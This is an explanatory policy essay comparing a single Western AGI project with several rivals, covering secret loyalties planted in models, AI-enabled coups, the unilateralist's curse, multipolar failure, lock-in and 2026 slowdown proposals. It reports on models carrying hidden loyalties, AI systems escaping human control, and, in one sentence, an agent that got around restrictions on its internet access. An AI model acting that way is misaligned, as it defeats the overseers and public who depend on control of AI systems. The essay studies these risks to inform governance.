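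As with the five regional systems, having several leading projects instead of one lowers the risk of harms that happen only if every project goes wrong, but raises the risk of harms that one careless project can cause. It is hard to seize a country with AI while rivals have equally good systems. But criminals who want a dangerous model need to steal only one, and several projects give them more chances to do so.

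### What rival projects protect against

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several. Forethought expects a single project to concentrate power, partly because no competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Competitors also have to sell good products widely and cheaply, so without them the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI. Because there is only one US president, the government can also work more closely with one project than with five, which would make the government and the project less independent of each other.

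The designers of a single project could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by barring the project from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the project would follow them as a matter of policy, whereas a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive. The rules would be easiest to drop once the project had become powerful.

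Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use such a position to take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others then deploy widely. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

Having several rival AI projects reduces the danger of secret loyalties by limiting what a plotter could control. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance at each project that an insider plants a secret loyalty in its model, and each team of experts that examines a model has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If there is only one project and only its own team looks, the chance of an undetected loyalty is 1.4 per cent. If five projects examine one another's models as well as their own, all five teams miss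 a given loyalty only 17 per cent of the time. The chance that some project has an undetected loyalty is still about 1.7 per cent, because insiders have five places to plant one, but the plotter would then control one of five comparable systems instead of the only one. The example assumes that companies give their competitors real access to their models, which they have commercial reasons to refuse.

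Starting with several projects leaves a government more options than starting with one. It can merge the projects later if competition proves dangerous, but breaking up a single project may require the consent of the people who control the most capable AI. This advantage is smaller if the main danger is theft, since merging the projects later would not recover a stolen model.

### What a single project could do better

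A developer with a long lead has time to stop and fix a problem. Suppose five Western developers are two months apart, and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind the leader. The leader can pause for two months before a Western rival catches up. If the five merged, the new project could pause for nine months before the Chinese developer caught up, and pooling their chips might extend the lead to 12. But if China responded by merging its own developers and gained six months, the lead would fall to six, and if Chinese spies stole the model, the lead would disappear.

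Forethought is unsure whether a merger would lengthen the American lead, because a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. The project might also be politically harder to stop, whatever its lead, if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China. The gain from ending the race among Western companies may also be modest, because regulation can slow that race and competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

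The case for one project is stronger on security. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of five developers, they have a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once that year. A single project's risk of theft could be more than four times that of each developer and still be lower than their combined risk. It could probably afford stronger defences too, though it would attract more determined attackers and, if it grew large enough, might have more staff and buildings to protect than the five together. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop criminals and small states than China, which could mount a serious attack and would have more reason to try.

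The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case of a single decision-maker in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own position and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, an AI system or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that separate powers cannot, such as arms races and the overuse of shared resources. He also recognised that if a singleton goes wrong, so does the whole civilisation.

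A single Western project would not be a singleton while China had a comparable project, so the most dangerous race would continue. The Western project might become a singleton later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself fast enough. The world would then have a singleton that nobody had openly chosen.

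Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. The judgement depends partly on how likely one thinks AI that pursues the wrong goals is to cause disaster, a chance Forethought puts below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a tenth but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would reduce that chance by only 1 point, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent should support the merger, because the reduction would be 4 points.

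Forethought argues that rising costs limit the number of AI projects without necessarily reducing it to one. It is replying to people who think debating whether to have one project or several is pointless because costs will leave only one. For example, if training AGI costs each project $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, two projects that split the revenue equally each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. With three, each would earn about $83 billion and lose money.

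There are also designs between these extremes. One central project could train and test the base models, then share them with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train larger models while keeping competition among sellers. But any flaw in the base model would carry over to all the companies' products, as it would with the regional systems built on a common base. Another design keeps several developers but requires a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This preserves some variety while giving the central body the power to stop all the developers. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

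### When any developer can release

The number of developers matters most when a release is dangerous and one of them is enough to make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even if everyone has good intentions. Each developer estimates whether a release would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain random errors. The most optimistic developer decides what happens, because the others cannot prevent it from going ahead. If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, then

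P(someone releases) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, the chance that at least one approves it is 23 per cent with five developers and 40 per cent with ten. A single project would bring the risk back to 5 per cent, but ten developers who pool their judgement can do much better. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, developers who average their ten estimates would approve the harmful release about once in ten million cases. Requiring several developers to agree also reduces the risk a great deal.

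| Approvals needed, out of ten | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can release) | 40% | Almost never |
| 2 | 8.6% | Almost never |
| 3 | 1.2% | Almost never |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| 10 (anyone can veto) | Almost never | 40% |

The last column shows the case where each developer also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good release to be harmful. If one objection is enough to stop a release, the most pessimistic developer decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

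A veto is still worthwhile if harmful releases are common or very damaging. Suppose one proposed release in ten is harmful. A veto then prevents a harmful release in 4 per cent of cases and blocks a good one in 36 per cent. For the veto to be better than letting anyone release, a harmful release must do more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but is unlikely for an ordinary coding assistant. A company could also use a veto to delay a competitor's product.

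Majority voting looks almost perfect in the table because the errors in it are independent. Developers who rely on the same safety tests will often be wrong together. If 2 percentage points of each developer's 5 per cent error rate come from misleading evidence that all ten share, the chance that at least one of them releases a harmful model falls from 40 per cent to 28 per cent. But a majority would approve the model 2 per cent of the time, thousands of times more often than in the table. Developers therefore gain more from a vote if they test in different ways before they compare results.

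The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Ten companies that all profit from releasing models might approve a release that most people would reject. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including everyone a decision affects, and excluding any party that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

Developers can reduce the curse without voting. Each can reason that its decision matters only if all the others have decided against the release, and that their reluctance is evidence of danger. In an example with normally distributed values and errors, Bostrom and colleagues find that a lone developer should act whenever its estimate is above zero, while each of four developers should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that agents who understand the curse can correct for it, so it is not a flaw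 in collective action as such. However, a company that understands the curse may still go ahead with a release because it fears losing a market to its rivals.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the advice to conform. Many people who are now admired acted against their peers' judgement. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember the successes better, or that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse moved them in the right direction.

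The unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo. If a regulator can withdraw nine in ten harmful models before they do serious damage, the 40 per cent chance of a harmful release becomes a 4 per cent chance of serious damage. With open weights, the chance of serious damage stays at 40 per cent because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. This is a reason to let developers release hosted models freely, but to require wider agreement before anyone publishes the weights of a model that could do great harm.

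### Harm from competition, with nobody to blame

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how many AI systems could destroy humanity without any one person or system being the main cause. In his story, competing software companies sell an AI that helps managers make decisions. Firms that let it run more of the business grow faster, and the others have to follow or fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, which depends less and less on people. Regulators can't keep up with the transactions. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them too much to stop them.

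Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because the competitive pressure is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off.

A modular economy keeps working when one firm stops because other firms can take over its work, but they can also take over its part in a harmful trend. This is a serious difficulty for the strategy of using many replaceable systems. Shutting down the worst company would achieve little if its customers moved to the second worst. Competition between firms also drives the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Critch recommends reducing this competitive pressure and creating ways for companies to cooperate,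 alongside the usual work on making each system safe.

Critics replied that if each firm's AI really served its owners, it would warn them and help them negotiate a way out. Critch answered that a board might tell its AI chief executive to stop consulting it because consultation slowed the company. Every board might want all the others to slow down too, but none would dare go first. He accepted that this is a failure of bargaining. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies with very capable advisers would reach and enforce an agreement, and the story includes no estimate of how likely they are to fail.

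Merging the AI developers would do little to reduce this danger. A single project could sell the same management software to thousands of competing firms, and those firms would face the same pressure to stop supervising it. The government would have to limit what the firms may automate, or require all of them to keep people in charge of certain decisions so that no firm lost customers by doing so.

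### The commitment that outlasts everyone

The largest irreversible commitment would be one that determined the future of civilisation. *What is lock-in?* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, who uses the term lock-in for a singleton's values never changing. Past regimes have not kept the same values forever, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and subjects or neighbours overthrow them.

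Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could record its goals in great detail, have AI systems carry them out, and check later systems against the original. If it also had enough military and economic power to resist any outside threat, they thought it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

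The same redundancy that protects a health service would also protect the regime. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its founding instructions in separate places, each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of damage in any year, and machines repair damaged copies from the majority every year. If the failures are independent, most of the copies will be damaged in the same year about once in two million billion years. A common cause, such as an error in the repair program, would be far more likely to end the arrangement, and this is also true of the health service.

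The argument requires that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that one group, or a coalition that agrees, obtains overwhelming power. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be possible, not that it is likely. Before that paper appeared, Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

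If lock-in is possible at all, it affects the choice between one project and several, because a good option could be lost for a million years rather than a century. For this reason, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for keeping options open until people understand much better what a good future would be. He favours a world with many cultures and political systems, in which better ideas can gradually persuade people. His argument supports having several projects, provided that none can impose its values on the rest.

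But competition can also close off options, for example through a war between rival projects or an outcome like the one Critch describes, in which companies that care only about growth replace all others. Preventing this might take a lasting authority, and MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more complete lock-in of values.

Constitutions already do this on a small scale, and a generation that locks in a safeguard cannot be sure it will serve later generations well. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its democratic order, because its drafters had seen a democracy vote away its own freedoms. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule was a compromise among 18th-century states, and it now gives a voter in Wyoming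 dozens of times the weight of one in California in Senate elections.

A safeguard can be set to expire unless people renew it, but then they may fail to renew a good one. If a ban must be renewed every ten years and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the ban has only a 39 per cent chance of lasting a century. Raising the chance of each renewal to 99 per cent increases this to 91 per cent. Whether a safeguard is permanent or expires should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. A permanent rule makes sense against something that nobody could ever undo, such as secretly giving one person control over every military AI system. Limits on the size of models may look foolish in 20 years, so an expiry date is safer for them.

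An early international AGI project could also have terms that its members can revise later. Forethought has considered a project that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements that gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes. A permanent treaty that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent. The members could renegotiate partly because the United States still needed their business. A country with a decisive lead in AGI might have less reason to give up its majority.

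### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for developers to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

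Such an agreement would make deployments easier to reverse, because a company that finds a flaw in its newest model is more likely to withdraw it if it will not lose customers to a competitor. Companies seldom want to pause development alone. According to Semafor, in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

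Evaluators inside each company could also weaken the unilateralist's curse, if they had the power to block a release. Suppose each developer and each evaluator independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful model. Both would approve it in 0.25 per cent of cases, and the chance that at least one of ten developers releases it would fall from 40 to about 2.5 per cent. Wrongly blocking a good model would do little harm, because each evaluator can stop only one company and the public would still get most good models from another. Evaluators who could only publish their concerns would have less effect.

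In 1974, American microbiologists set a precedent for a temporary halt when they agreed to suspend some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case of scientists overcoming the unilateralist's curse by consensus. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and they faced no equivalent of the race between the United States and China.

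That race is the main objection to slowing down. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If only American companies slow down, China may catch up, and a shorter lead, as calculated earlier, leaves less time to pause when it matters most. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI also acted alone when it announced, by 25 September, a pause in training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These cases show that companies will stop for a fault they have found in their own systems, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger its rivals were ignoring.

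A slowdown could also end with a sudden jump in the size of training runs. If developers' computing power doubles every year, a two-year pause in large training runs could be followed by a run four times the size of the last one. Developers would skip the intermediate sizes at which they might have noticed a new danger. A limit that rises gradually, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, avoids this jump. An agreement among the leading companies to limit output also looks much like a cartel, and it could keep out the smaller rivals that make the market less concentrated. A government could reduce this risk by setting the limits itself.

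Some critics of delay ask whether the same caution would have justified postponing the industrial revolution. The answer depends on what people would have learned in the meantime. Waiting a century without learning more about pollution or public health would have achieved little, but spending a year testing a specific AI model for a specific danger might prevent a permanent loss.

By early October 2026, the proposals had produced some promises but no binding limit on the pace of development. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Nobody can enforce it in court. Four days earlier, the United States had announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.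 Such a channel would let each government ask about an accident before assuming it was an attack, but neither has agreed to slow AI development.
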